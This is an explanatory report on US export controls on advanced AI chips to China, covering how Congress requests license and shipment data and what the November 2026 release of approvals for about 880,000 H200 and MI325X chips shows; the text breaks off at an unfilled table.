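# Congressional Requests for AI Chip Shipment Data and What They Show About Export Controls

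## The chip restrictions and the records that one chip leaves behind

The United States has restricted the export of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China since October 2022. Congress passed the law behind the restrictions, but the Commerce Department administers them, so members of Congress who want to know whether they work have to request licenses from the department, sales figures from the chip companies, and shipping records from whoever holds them. No single record covers a chip's whole history, so the answer depends a good deal on which records a committee gets.

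An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. The American company Nvidia dominates the market with chips such as the H100, H200 and H20, and its main American rival, AMD, sells the comparable MI325X. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Running a finished model, called inference, depends heavily on how fast each chip can read its memory. US regulators rate computing speed by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H200 performs roughly 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

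The US government justifies the restrictions mainly on military grounds. According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2022), US officials cited China's rapid progress in building very large supercomputers with military uses and AI's role in processing data on such machines.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the controls, grants licenses and investigates violations. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). An export license is permission from BIS for a named seller to send a stated quantity of goods to a named buyer. Depending on the goods, BIS reviews applications case by case or applies a "presumption of denial", which means the applicant should expect a refusal. BIS also claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, so a chip can fall under US rules without entering the United States.

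### The rules from 2022 to 2026

BIS announced the first chip rules on October 7, 2022. Its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), described the target as "certain high-end chips used in military applications". The rules restricted chips that both computed fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market. These had slower connections between chips, so Nvidia could sell them lawfully.

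A year later, BIS closed that gap with a package of rules it announced on October 17, 2023, in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard, BIS dropped the test of connection speed, so that computing performance alone could make a chip subject to a license. It also added a test of "performance density", roughly performance per square millimeter of silicon. A small chip can have a modest total score but a high density, and BIS wanted to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". The new tests covered the A800 and H800, ABC 17 News reported, citing an Nvidia filing.

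In the 2023 package, BIS also introduced a worldwide license requirement based on where the buyer was headquartered, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. From November 17, 2023, a shipment to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia needed a license, just as a shipment to Shanghai did.

Nvidia then built the H20 to fit under the new limits. It computes far more slowly than the H100 but has fast memory, which suits it to inference. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it would also need a license for the H20 (Fortune, 2025). The company took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments.

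The government reversed itself that summer. Nvidia announced in July that it would apply to resume H20 sales, and in August President Trump confirmed that the company would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from certain chip sales to China, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*. In a July 18 letter, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), objected that the H20 outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers could produce. He asked Commerce how many H20s it expected to go to China and who would receive them. Few were sold under license, at least at first. Game Industry Library (2025), summarizing Nvidia's filing for the quarter that ended in October 2025, put H20 revenue under the new licenses at about $50 million.

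In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the much more powerful H200. BIS turned that decision into a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026. As of early December 2026 the main rules for China are these:

- BIS reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and MI325X both fit. The chips must leave from the United States, and the applicant must meet conditions on supply, security and testing.
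- Chips above those limits face a presumption of denial.
- Companies with headquarters in China need a license wherever their data centers are, and sales to their sites abroad face a presumption of denial.
- Since November 19, 2026, exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The same rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts the renting of large amounts of foreign computing power to Chinese companies.

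By 2026, some exporters were unsure whether the headquarters requirement still applied. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration had folded part of it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader worldwide licensing plan, which BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce. In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, BIS confirmed that the headquarters requirement was still in effect. The November rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

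Chip controls may change again if the annual defense bill before Congress in December 2026 becomes law. The bill includes language from three earlier bills on chip controls, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026).

### From the factory to the end user

Nvidia designs the H200 but owns no chip factory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the silicon in Taiwan, and a packaging line joins it to stacks of fast memory. The factory's production and delivery records identify the designer that ordered the chips, but rarely the organization that will run them. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued due-diligence procedures for factories and packagers in January 2025, so these companies also keep files on the chip designers they work for.

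The chip then goes to a server maker, such as Dell, Supermicro or Foxconn, which typically mounts eight chips in one machine with ordinary processors, cooling and network equipment. Customs papers may then describe the shipment as computers, with no mention of the chips. The server maker may deliver straight to a data center or sell through a distributor, which may sell to another distributor. Each resale creates an invoice, freight papers and sometimes a signed statement of who will use the equipment. Private firms, many of them outside the United States, keep these papers.

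The end user is the organization that operates the chip. It may be an AI developer with its own data center or a cloud company that rents out time on its servers. BIS calls the cloud company's customers "remote end users". Their names appear in the cloud company's contracts and logs, but not in the shipping papers.

A customer's billing address can differ from the place where the goods are shipped. In the quarter Nvidia reported in August 2025, customers with a billing address in Singapore accounted for $10.1 billion of its revenue, up 80 percent. According to Fortune, Nvidia said that the products behind such revenue were "almost always shipped elsewhere" and that US-based customers accounted for 99 percent of the controlled data-center revenue it billed there. The $10.1 billion therefore doesn't measure how many chips are in Singapore, and it can't establish where the chips went.

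A license is even weaker evidence of a shipment, because the seller may never use it. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released BIS records of approvals for 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). This is consistent with what Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, had told the same committee in July, that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as reported in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

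The licensed H200s pass through the United States on their way to China, which leaves more American paperwork than usual. Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees, described the route in a letter of November 12 (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). Nvidia brings the chips from Taiwan to the United States for a security review, a 25 percent tariff is due on entry, and the chips then leave for China under license. This route should produce a US import record, a testing laboratory's certificate and a filing in the Automated Export System, the government's database of goods leaving the country. A server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia produces none of these records, even where BIS rules apply to it.

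The table lists the records in the order of the chip's journey. "Routinely" means without a special request and includes anything the public can read.

| Step | Record | Who holds it | Does Congress see it routinely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory and packaging plant in Taiwan | Production and delivery records; due-diligence files on chip designers | The manufacturers | No |
| Departure from Taiwan | Export declaration with goods, value and destination | Taiwan's customs authority | Published totals only |
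| Sale by the chip designer | Orders, invoices, delivery addresses | Nvidia or AMD | Only the revenue totals in public financial reports |
| License, where the rules require one | Application, supporting certifications, BIS decision | BIS and the applicant | No; mostly on request |
| Passage through the United States (licensed H200s) | Import entry, laboratory certificate, Automated Export System filing | US customs, Census Bureau, BIS and the exporter | Published trade totals only |
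| Server maker | Serial numbers, invoices, delivery papers | The server maker | Only revenue totals, if the company is publicly traded |
| Distributor or broker | Resale invoices, freight papers, end-user statements | Private firms, often abroad | No |
| Cloud company or other end user | Equipment inventories; for cloud companies, customer contracts and usage logs | The operator; for licensed H200s, BIS also gets a list of intended remote users in China and certain other countries | No |
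| End-use check, if BIS makes one | Inspection report | BIS | No; mostly on request |

Congress receives almost entirely totals without asking, and these don't identify buyers. The records that would show which building a given chip is in are privately held and appear near the bottom of the table. License files fall in between, because the government already has them but rarely releases them. In a Reuters story published by AsiaOne as *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called his November release "the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act".

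US exporters must keep their export records for five years. For records from the first months of the 2022 controls, that requirement will begin to expire in late 2027. Wyden and Neal's letter asked Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia's licenses, the tariff and its communications with the company, but did not yet ask for copies.

### Diversion and substitution

Diversion means moving a chip to a buyer, place or use that the rules forbid, often after a lawful first sale. Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer outside the United States, is a suspected example. The Senate Finance Committee letter cites press reports that the company was suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips into China, and that Commerce suspended an investigation of it after Nvidia contacted the department.

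Substitution means using permitted chips, Chinese-made chips, or computing rented abroad in place of restricted chips. The standard example is the H20, which exporters could sell to China without a license until April 2025, so a Chinese developer could get capable hardware legally. The House Select Committee on the CCP holds that H20s directly enabled the Chinese company DeepSeek to develop R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025.

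Whether the chip controls are obeyed and whether they limit Chinese developers' computing power are separate questions, and evidence on one can mislead about the other. As a hypothetical example, suppose that Chinese developers would buy one million restricted chips a year if there were no controls. In the first case, nobody smuggles anything, but the developers lawfully buy 1.5 million weaker chips, each with 60 percent of the performance. That gives them the equivalent of 900,000 restricted chips, so the controls have reduced their computing power by only 10 percent. In the second case, smugglers bring in 300,000 restricted chips and no useful substitute exists, so the controls have reduced it by 70 percent. A committee that counted only violations would wrongly conclude that the controls worked better in the first case.

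What counts as diversion rather than substitution also changes whenever BIS changes a rule. An unlicensed H20 shipment to China could be lawful in March 2025 and a violation in May. The legality of computing rented abroad is harder to tie to a date. BIS now requires a license for large-scale rentals to Chinese companies, but its November rule also takes positions on the legality of earlier arrangements. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls those positions "contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A shipping record without a date, or a cloud contract without start and end dates, is therefore not enough to establish whether anyone broke the law.

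## How Congress asks for export data and what the law lets it see

How much a member of Congress can learn about chip exports depends on the member's committee, rank on it, and party. The tools, roughly from weakest to strongest, are a letter, a demand to preserve records, a request under ECRA, a transcribed interview, and a subpoena.

### Letters and preservation demands

Any member of Congress can ask an agency or a company for anything by letter, but the letter alone doesn't oblige anyone to answer. On June 1, 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, sent four questions about export compliance to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and the chair of its board's audit committee. In her Senate Banking Committee letter (2026), she asked for answers by June 18, but as a member of the minority she couldn't enforce the deadline.

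A letter from Congress usually starts a negotiation. Garvey (2021) testified for the Congressional Research Service that Congress may turn to a subpoena when someone blocks an inquiry by withholding information, or when negotiation fails or seems inappropriate.

A preservation demand is a request that the recipient keep records. It doesn't give Congress any records, but it increases the risk for anyone who later destroys them. In their November 2026 letter to Commerce, Wyden and Neal cited two criminal statutes. As the Senate Finance Committee letter summarizes them, destroying records to impede a congressional investigation carries up to five years in prison, and destroying them to influence a matter under a federal agency's jurisdiction carries up to 20. Both statutes apply whether or not anyone sends a letter, but an official who has received one can hardly claim not to have known about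 the inquiry.

### Requests under ECRA

Section 1761(h) of ECRA requires Commerce to make information available to a committee or subcommittee "of appropriate jurisdiction" when its chairman or ranking member asks. This covers any information the government has obtained under the act or the export regulations, including license applications. The ranking member is the senior member from the minority party, so both parties have the same right to read license files. Other members have to go through the chairman or ranking member.

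Congress didn't list the eligible committees in that provision, but two have a clear claim. *Rules of the Committee on Foreign Affairs, 119th Congress* (2025) assigns the House Foreign Affairs Committee oversight of Commerce's activities under ECRA. Elsewhere in the act, Congress requires the president to notify that committee and the Senate Banking Committee before changing the export regulations. Wyden and Neal have a less certain claim because they base their inquiry on their committees' jurisdiction over taxes and tariffs. That jurisdiction covers the 25 percent tariff on H200s, but Commerce could argue that it doesn't extend to license files.

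The right covers only what the government already has, so it doesn't include Nvidia's order book or a Malaysian distributor's invoices until Commerce collects them. Commerce can subpoena records from anyone subject to the act and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Commerce investigators requested records from Nvidia in May 2025 as part of their Megaspeed investigation. Under the text of the law, a chairman or ranking member with jurisdiction could ask Commerce for any records Nvidia handed over.

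Section 1761(h) sets no deadline for Commerce to answer Congress and no penalty for refusing. The court procedure elsewhere in section 1761 applies to Commerce's own subpoenas. If Commerce ignores a ranking member, that member can complain publicly or try to persuade the chairman to issue a subpoena, but the section offers no other remedy.

### Interviews and subpoenas

In a transcribed interview, a committee questions a witness in private and keeps a full record. The witness comes voluntarily, though sometimes under threat of a subpoena. On November 12, 2026, Moolenaar said House committees would subpoena Nvidia's Jensen Huang if he didn't agree to a date (Mollenkamp, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, 2026). Five days later, the committees announced in *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026) that Huang and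 Teter had "voluntarily agreed" to appear.

Interviews are a poor way to get shipment figures. Huang answered questions under oath for 11 hours on December 1. The committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in the 253-page record, according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026). Gioino's *Jensen Huang admits some Nvidia chips ended up in China* (2026) reports that the Republican majority's summary lists the number of chips Nvidia sold to Megaspeed among the things he couldn't recall or didn't know. A chief executive might honestly not remember such a number. The company's sales records would be a better source, and a committee needs to obtain those as documents.

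A subpoena orders a person to testify or produce documents. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee can issue one after consulting the ranking member, whose consent he doesn't need. The committee can also authorize one by majority vote. Most Senate committees let their chairs issue subpoenas, according to the Congressional Research Service, although some attach conditions or give the ranking member a role. A minority member who wants a subpoena therefore generally needs help from the majority.

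If the recipient refuses, the committee can vote to seek a contempt citation. According to House Practice, a guide to the chamber's procedures, the full House then votes on a resolution, and a US attorney seeks an indictment. The penalty is a fine of up to $1,000 and up to a year in prison. Congress can also ask a federal court to declare that the recipient must comply.

These threats carry less weight with a Commerce official than with a company. US attorneys belong to the executive branch, so a criminal case would require the administration to prosecute one of its own officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Subpoenas* says recent disputes could suggest that the existing tools are sometimes inadequate, particularly against current or former executive officials. The House cited one such official, Environmental Protection Agency head Anne Gorsuch, for contempt during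 the 1981–1982 Congress after she failed to give a subcommittee documents it had subpoenaed.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee and then withdrew. In December 2026, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, called the refusal "troubling and potentially telling", summoned Kessler, the head of BIS, and wrote that he was "prepared to compel" Lutnick to testify. By December 8, Lutnick was scheduled to testify on December 17.

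### What changes in January 2027

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January (Reed and Freeman, 2026, *Democratic leaders outline agenda after sweeping Congress in midterms*). If the parties follow their usual practice, Warren will chair Senate Banking, and Gregory Meeks, now the ranking member of House Foreign Affairs, will chair that committee.

Warren and Meeks can already read license files, because ECRA gives ranking members access. The Republicans who replace them as ranking members will have the same access. As chairs, Warren and Meeks would control subpoenas and hearings, and their party would have the votes to publish confidential records. The current House Foreign Affairs rules cover only the Congress that is ending, so the new committee could write different subpoena rules.

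The new majority will also have more say over Commerce's budget. Chris Van Hollen, the Democratic senator in line to chair the subcommittee that oversees the department's funding, has said he is prepared to withhold money from the department, Mollman reports. Unlike a contempt case, withholding money doesn't depend on a federal prosecutor.

The Trump administration will still run Commerce and the Justice Department, so enforcing a subpoena against an official will be no easier than before. Companies are more vulnerable to subpoenas, and new committee chairs could demand delivery addresses and serial numbers from Nvidia or an American server maker. Congress can get that information through an ECRA request only if Commerce has already collected it. A foreign distributor with no American business would be much harder to compel.

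### When a committee may publish

Under section 1761(h), the public can't see license applications, licenses, Commerce's licensing decisions or evidence from its investigations, even through the Freedom of Information Act. The same goes for companies' requests for advisory opinions and for information obtained under international agreements. The Commerce secretary can release these records after determining that release is in the national interest.

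A committee can publish without the secretary's agreement, but neither it nor any of its members may disclose information submitted "on a confidential basis" unless "the full committee determines" that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. A chairman can request records on his own, but under that wording he needs the full committee's determination to publish confidential ones.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee released license records in November 2026. Its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) stated that Mast had "exercised his authorities" under ECRA but mentioned no vote. The committee may have made the determination without announcing it, or Mast may think that the companies didn't submit the information confidentially. If neither is true, the release is hard to reconcile with the statute.

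Congress can also get export data through its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. Commerce can't cite section 1761 to withhold information from the office's auditors, who may share confidential material with Congress but not with the public.

A different law keeps exporters' customs filings confidential. Title 13 of the U.S. Code (2017) exempts shippers' export declarations, and the filings that replaced them, from public disclosure unless the Commerce secretary finds the exemption contrary to the national interest. The regulation in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal rules, requires the secretary to treat both confidentiality and national security as important parts of that interest. A separate rule lets shippers ask for their names and addresses on outbound cargo manifests to be kept confidential.

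Unlike ECRA, the Title 13 exemption doesn't give chairmen and ranking members a right of access. But a 1999 law on the Automated Export System, reproduced in notes to the U.S. Code (2000), bars officials from treating it as authority to withhold information from Congress. A committee therefore has a good argument for seeing the filings. It should ask for them by name because they record goods leaving the country, which licenses don't.

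### The annual report under Public Law 119-34

Until 2025, committees had to know what export data to ask for. Congress then passed the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), Public Law 119-34, which Trump signed on August 19, 2025. Commerce must now report export licensing information to House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking at least once a year, subject to available funding, without waiting for a request. The law firm Akin Gump pointed out in *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) that the law gave Congress no new right of access.

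According to Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, Congress acted out of concern that BIS was approving too many exports of advanced technology to China. For the preceding year, each report must give:

- the name of each license applicant, a brief description of the item, and its export control number and the reason for control, if applicable
- the end user's name and location
- the estimated value, BIS's decision and the date of the application
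- the date, location and result of any end-use check, which is a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer promised
- aggregate statistics on the applications

The law doesn't require Commerce to state how many chips each application covers or whether any of them shipped. A committee could roughly estimate the quantity by dividing the estimated value by a typical chip price, but this would only be the quantity proposed for sale.

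The report covers only applications and end-use checks that involve a "covered entity", which has to meet two conditions. It must be in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It must also be on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations to which exports need a license, or on BIS's separate Military End-User List. Three sales show how much this leaves out:

- **A Chinese company on the Entity List.** Both conditions hold, so Commerce must report any license application to supply it, including one that BIS refused.
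- **A Chinese company on neither BIS list.** Commerce doesn't have to report the application, however large the order. The Pentagon keeps its own list of Chinese military companies, and a place on that list doesn't count. Mast's committee described Alibaba and Tencent, two of the approved buyers in its November release, as being on the Pentagon's list. Unless they are also on a BIS list, their licenses fall outside the annual report.
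- **A cloud company in Singapore.** Singapore isn't under a US arms embargo, so the company isn't covered even if BIS lists it. Megaspeed is a real example. BIS added it to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, but a Singapore location keeps it outside the definition. Customers in China who use such a company's chips over the internet don't change that.

The report therefore misses much of what Congress has been investigating. It also can't include sales made without a license application, whether because the rules didn't require a license or because the seller broke them.

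The first report was due by August 19, 2026. There is no public confirmation that Commerce delivered it, but most of the contents are confidential and neither committee has to announce that it received the report. The November release doesn't show whether Commerce delivered it. The release included chip counts, which the annual report need not contain, so the committee may have obtained those records through a separate request.

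### What members asked for

Between December 2025 and December 2026, members' requests shifted from licenses toward communications. The South China Morning Post's *Lawmakers want US to disclose any approvals of Nvidia H200 China licences* reports that in the first request, Warren and Meeks asked Commerce for all applications to sell H200s to Chinese companies and for disclosure of each approval within 48 hours. As ranking members, they had a strong claim to the applications under ECRA. Section 1761(h) requires neither the 48-hour deadline nor the briefing they wanted before any approval.

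The next letter followed the indictment of three people linked to Supermicro. In that Senate Banking Committee letter, dated March 23, 2026, Warren and Jim Banks, a Republican senator, asked Commerce to act on licenses and examine Nvidia's public statements, but they didn't request any documents or figures. In June, Warren asked Nvidia about its board's oversight, including what records the audit committee had received to support executives' statements that there was "no evidence" of diversion. She didn't ask how many chips Nvidia had shipped or where it had shipped them.

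The preservation demands came after press reports about Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive and Nvidia's contacts with Commerce. Warren and Chris Coons, another Democratic senator, sent theirs to Commerce, the State Department and the White House in a Senate Banking Committee letter dated November 11, 2026. Most of the items they listed are memoranda, messages and meeting notes. The list also includes records of "inventory verifications" at sites in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or other countries, an item that bears directly on where chips are.

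Scott wrote to Commerce within hours of Huang's interview and then to Nvidia (Williams and Cirrone, 2026, *Sen Tim Scott orders Nvidia to preserve records in China chip investigation*). He asked Commerce for a list of all "is informed" letters since January 1, 2025. BIS uses these letters to tell a company that it needs a license to supply a particular customer. Nvidia says Megaspeed was never the subject of one, and the list would show whether that is true.

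| Date | From | To | Request | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Warren, Meeks | Commerce | All H200 applications for Chinese companies; approvals within 48 hours; a briefing first | Licenses, including the quantities they state |
| March 23, 2026 | Banks, Warren | Commerce | Pause and review licenses for China and Southeast Asian intermediaries; require auditable promises from buyers; examine Nvidia's statements | Action by Commerce |
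| June 1, 2026 | Warren | Nvidia | Answers to four questions | Board oversight |
| November 11, 2026 | Warren, Coons | Commerce, State, White House | Preserve records; confirm by November 17; brief Congress | Communications and investigation files |
| November 12, 2026 | Wyden, Neal | Commerce | Preserve records | Tariff, licenses and communications |
| Early December 2026 | Scott | Commerce | Preserve records; list "is informed" letters | Communications, including formal notices to companies |
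| December 3, 2026 | Scott | Nvidia | Preserve records, with a date of December 10 | Alleged diversion, internal reviews and contacts with the Justice Department |

Only the December 2025 request would directly produce chip quantities, and these would be the amounts sellers applied to export. The records requested later may show whether Nvidia influenced an investigation, but they are unlikely to show how many chips reached China. The House Select Committee's April 2025 request to Nvidia for sales data was better suited to finding that number.

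### The case for secrecy

A license application can reveal a company's customers, prices and plans, all of which a competitor could use. Luciano Racco, a trade lawyer at Foley Hoag, told Export Compliance Daily that a company could sue over a leak from the annual report, but that its reputation would already have suffered. He also expected BIS to take longer over the applications it must report, and some companies to question whether a sale was worth the attention from Congress. Applicants who expect publication may volunteer less, which would leave BIS with worse information for its decisions.

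These are better arguments against publishing company files than against letting committees read them. A committee can study individual applications in private and publish totals, and Congress exempted the annual report's aggregate statistics from that report's confidentiality rule. The annual report might deter some applications, but it covers only buyers that BIS has already listed, and members who think BIS approves too many of those sales may welcome fewer applications.

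Open investigations are a harder case because a suspect who learns of one can move chips or destroy records. Congress accepted this concern in Public Law 119-34 by telling Commerce to leave out information that might jeopardize an ongoing investigation. But it made no such exception to the right to request records under section 1761(h), so Commerce can't rely on section 1761 to withhold investigation files. It may have other legal grounds for refusing, such as executive privilege, and it can ask a committee to wait or to read the files in private.

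The wait can also be long. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and didn't put the company on the Entity List until November 2026. If Congress had to wait for every investigation to close, officials could delay a case for years and no committee could find out why.

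## License records: what the Commerce Department approved

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS records of applications to sell two AI chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, to companies in China. Sellers had asked to export 3,444,160 chips between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS approved 879,868 of them, about 26 percent, in 21 licenses, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The committee's announcement of the release gave matching rounded totals. The figures come from a BIS summary dated May 11, 2026, and BIS had marked the approved licenses "Approved, not shipped".

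Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that committee members voted that day to make the documents public. Such a vote could serve as the full-committee determination that ECRA requires for confidential records. Members may have had the figures for months. Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified on July 14 that Commerce had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status.

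### The approved buyers

The committee singled out four buyers, all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies: the internet companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and the carmaker BYD.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All others | 607,868 | 69.1% |
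| Total | 879,868 | 100% |

The remaining buyers probably include TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the online retailer JD.com, both of which Quartz (2026) listed among the approved companies in May. The total may have grown since then. Reuters reported in July that a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms were among the latest to receive approval.

Stock-market coverage of the release split the total into 579,868 Nvidia chips and 300,000 AMD chips. The committee's announcement doesn't include this breakdown, so calculations that rely on it are less certain than those based on the total.

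A company's presence on the Pentagon's list doesn't prove that BIS broke its own rule by approving sales to it. According to Inquisitr, which cites Bloomberg Law, the Pentagon added some of the approved companies only after BIS had cleared their licenses. BIS also applies its own tests, based on its definition of a military end user and on the Entity List, and a company on the Pentagon's list can still pass them. The approvals do raise the question of why two departments treated the same companies so differently.

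### The January 2026 rule

The January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of denial for H200 sales to China with case-by-case review. Besides setting performance limits, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the seller to certify, with supporting information, that:

- the sale won't delay any US customer's order for advanced chips, or take factory capacity from chips meant for US users
- exports of that chip to China and Macau will total no more than 50 percent of the amount shipped to US customers for use in the United States, measured in computing performance
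- the chips aren't for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons uses, and no company on the Entity List will take part in the sale or get remote access
- the buyer screens its own cloud customers, and the seller has described that screening and the site's physical security to BIS
- BIS has a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran
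- a buyer that rents out computing won't pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users unless BIS agrees
- an independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States will test a sample from every shipment there before export

The 50 percent limit is the easiest condition to check. If the reported split is right, Nvidia would need to have shipped about 1.16 million H200s to US customers before it could export all 579,868 approved chips, and AMD would need to have shipped about 600,000 MI325Xs. The limit counts US shipments from the chip's launch until the date of the application. The seller has to give BIS that number, so a committee with access to the application files could check whether the approved exports were within the limit.

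The other conditions are harder to verify. The laboratory confirms that a chip is no more powerful than the seller described, but it doesn't investigate the buyer. The buyer provides information about cloud customers through the seller. BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it considered appropriate. The rule doesn't require anyone to report where the chips are after delivery.

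Some of the Chinese buyers also commented on the terms. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House investigators that around early 2026 Kessler sent him proposed national security conditions for H200 sales. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Teter shared them with Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, and the companies proposed edits. At Kessler's request, he then presented the companies' position on a call with several US agencies.

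Regulators often ask companies whether a proposed requirement is workable, but here the buyers were commenting on safeguards against their own misuse of the chips. The committee's summary leaves out which edits BIS accepted and whether the draft was for the rule or for individual licenses. Congress would need the drafts to find out whether the buyers weakened the safeguards.

### How closely did BIS review the applications?

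Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny". Commerce replied that its rule adds significant national security requirements for applicants.

The 26 percent approval figure is weak evidence for Commerce because sellers had little reason to ask for less than they wanted. On December 19, 2025, before BIS had issued the rule, Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. BIS requires a purchase order with an application for AI chips, but the order may be contingent on approval, according to the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile. A buyer can therefore order a very large number of chips without committing to pay for them.

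The requests may also overlap. Quartz reported that BIS had authorized the server makers Lenovo and Foxconn to act as distributors, so more than one seller could have applied to supply the same customer. If that happened, the 3.44 million figure overstates the number of chips that Chinese companies wanted.

A quantity limit could explain much of the reduction. Quartz, citing Reuters, reported that the license terms limited each approved company to 75,000 chips. Alibaba was approved for that number and Tencent for twice as many, which would fit the limit if BIS counted a subsidiary as a separate company. A uniform limit restricts how much computing power China gets without requiring BIS to decide whether a particular buyer can be trusted.

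Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, the committee said. The companies had an interest in that answer because they wanted the sales, and identical ratings can't help officials decide which applications need more attention.

The committee also highlighted three firms that appeared on multiple Nvidia applications: Maginfra, New Matrix Information Technologies and Aivres Systems. Its summary cited public reports that raised questions about diversion through them. Committee chairman Brian Mast called Maginfra and New Matrix suspected "smuggling fronts", but left open whether BIS had approved any sales to them.

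Teter confirmed in his interview that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use Maginfra and New Matrix as facilitators for H200 sales. When investigators asked him about reports that the firms might be smuggling fronts, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered, according to the committee's summary. It matters under the January rule because BIS may allow a commercial buyer in Beijing to have H200s while forbidding a military user in the same city from having them. An unreliable intermediary could divert chips to the military user without moving them across a border.

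### From approval to delivery

For months after Trump decided to allow the sales, Nvidia delivered no H200s to China. David Peters, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on February 24 that the company hadn't sold any there (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified in April that none had been sent. In May, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but none had been delivered.

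The Chinese government was a major reason for the delay. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that Beijing had told domestic technology companies to pause H200 orders. China's State Council was also pushing a supply-chain security review meant to reduce dependence on American chips. The low number of deliveries therefore can't be credited to US export controls, since the US government had approved hundreds of thousands of chips by May.

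Kessler testified on July 14 that deliveries had started but that the number was "very few". According to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026), H200 sales to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-center revenue for the quarter that ended on July 26, which puts them below $890 million.

Nvidia assumed no data-center computing revenue from China in its forecast for the quarter ending October 25. But in November it reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of the H200 and related chips for that quarter. Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

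Nvidia's revenue gives a rough idea of how many approved chips it delivered. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion in revenue would represent 80,000 chips, or 14 percent of Nvidia's reported 579,868 approvals. The next table shows how the estimate changes with the price. The last column adds $890 million, the most that H200 sales could have brought in during the July quarter.

| Assumed price per chip | Chips in the October quarter | Share of Nvidia's approvals | Maximum share with the July quarter added |
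|---|---|---|---|
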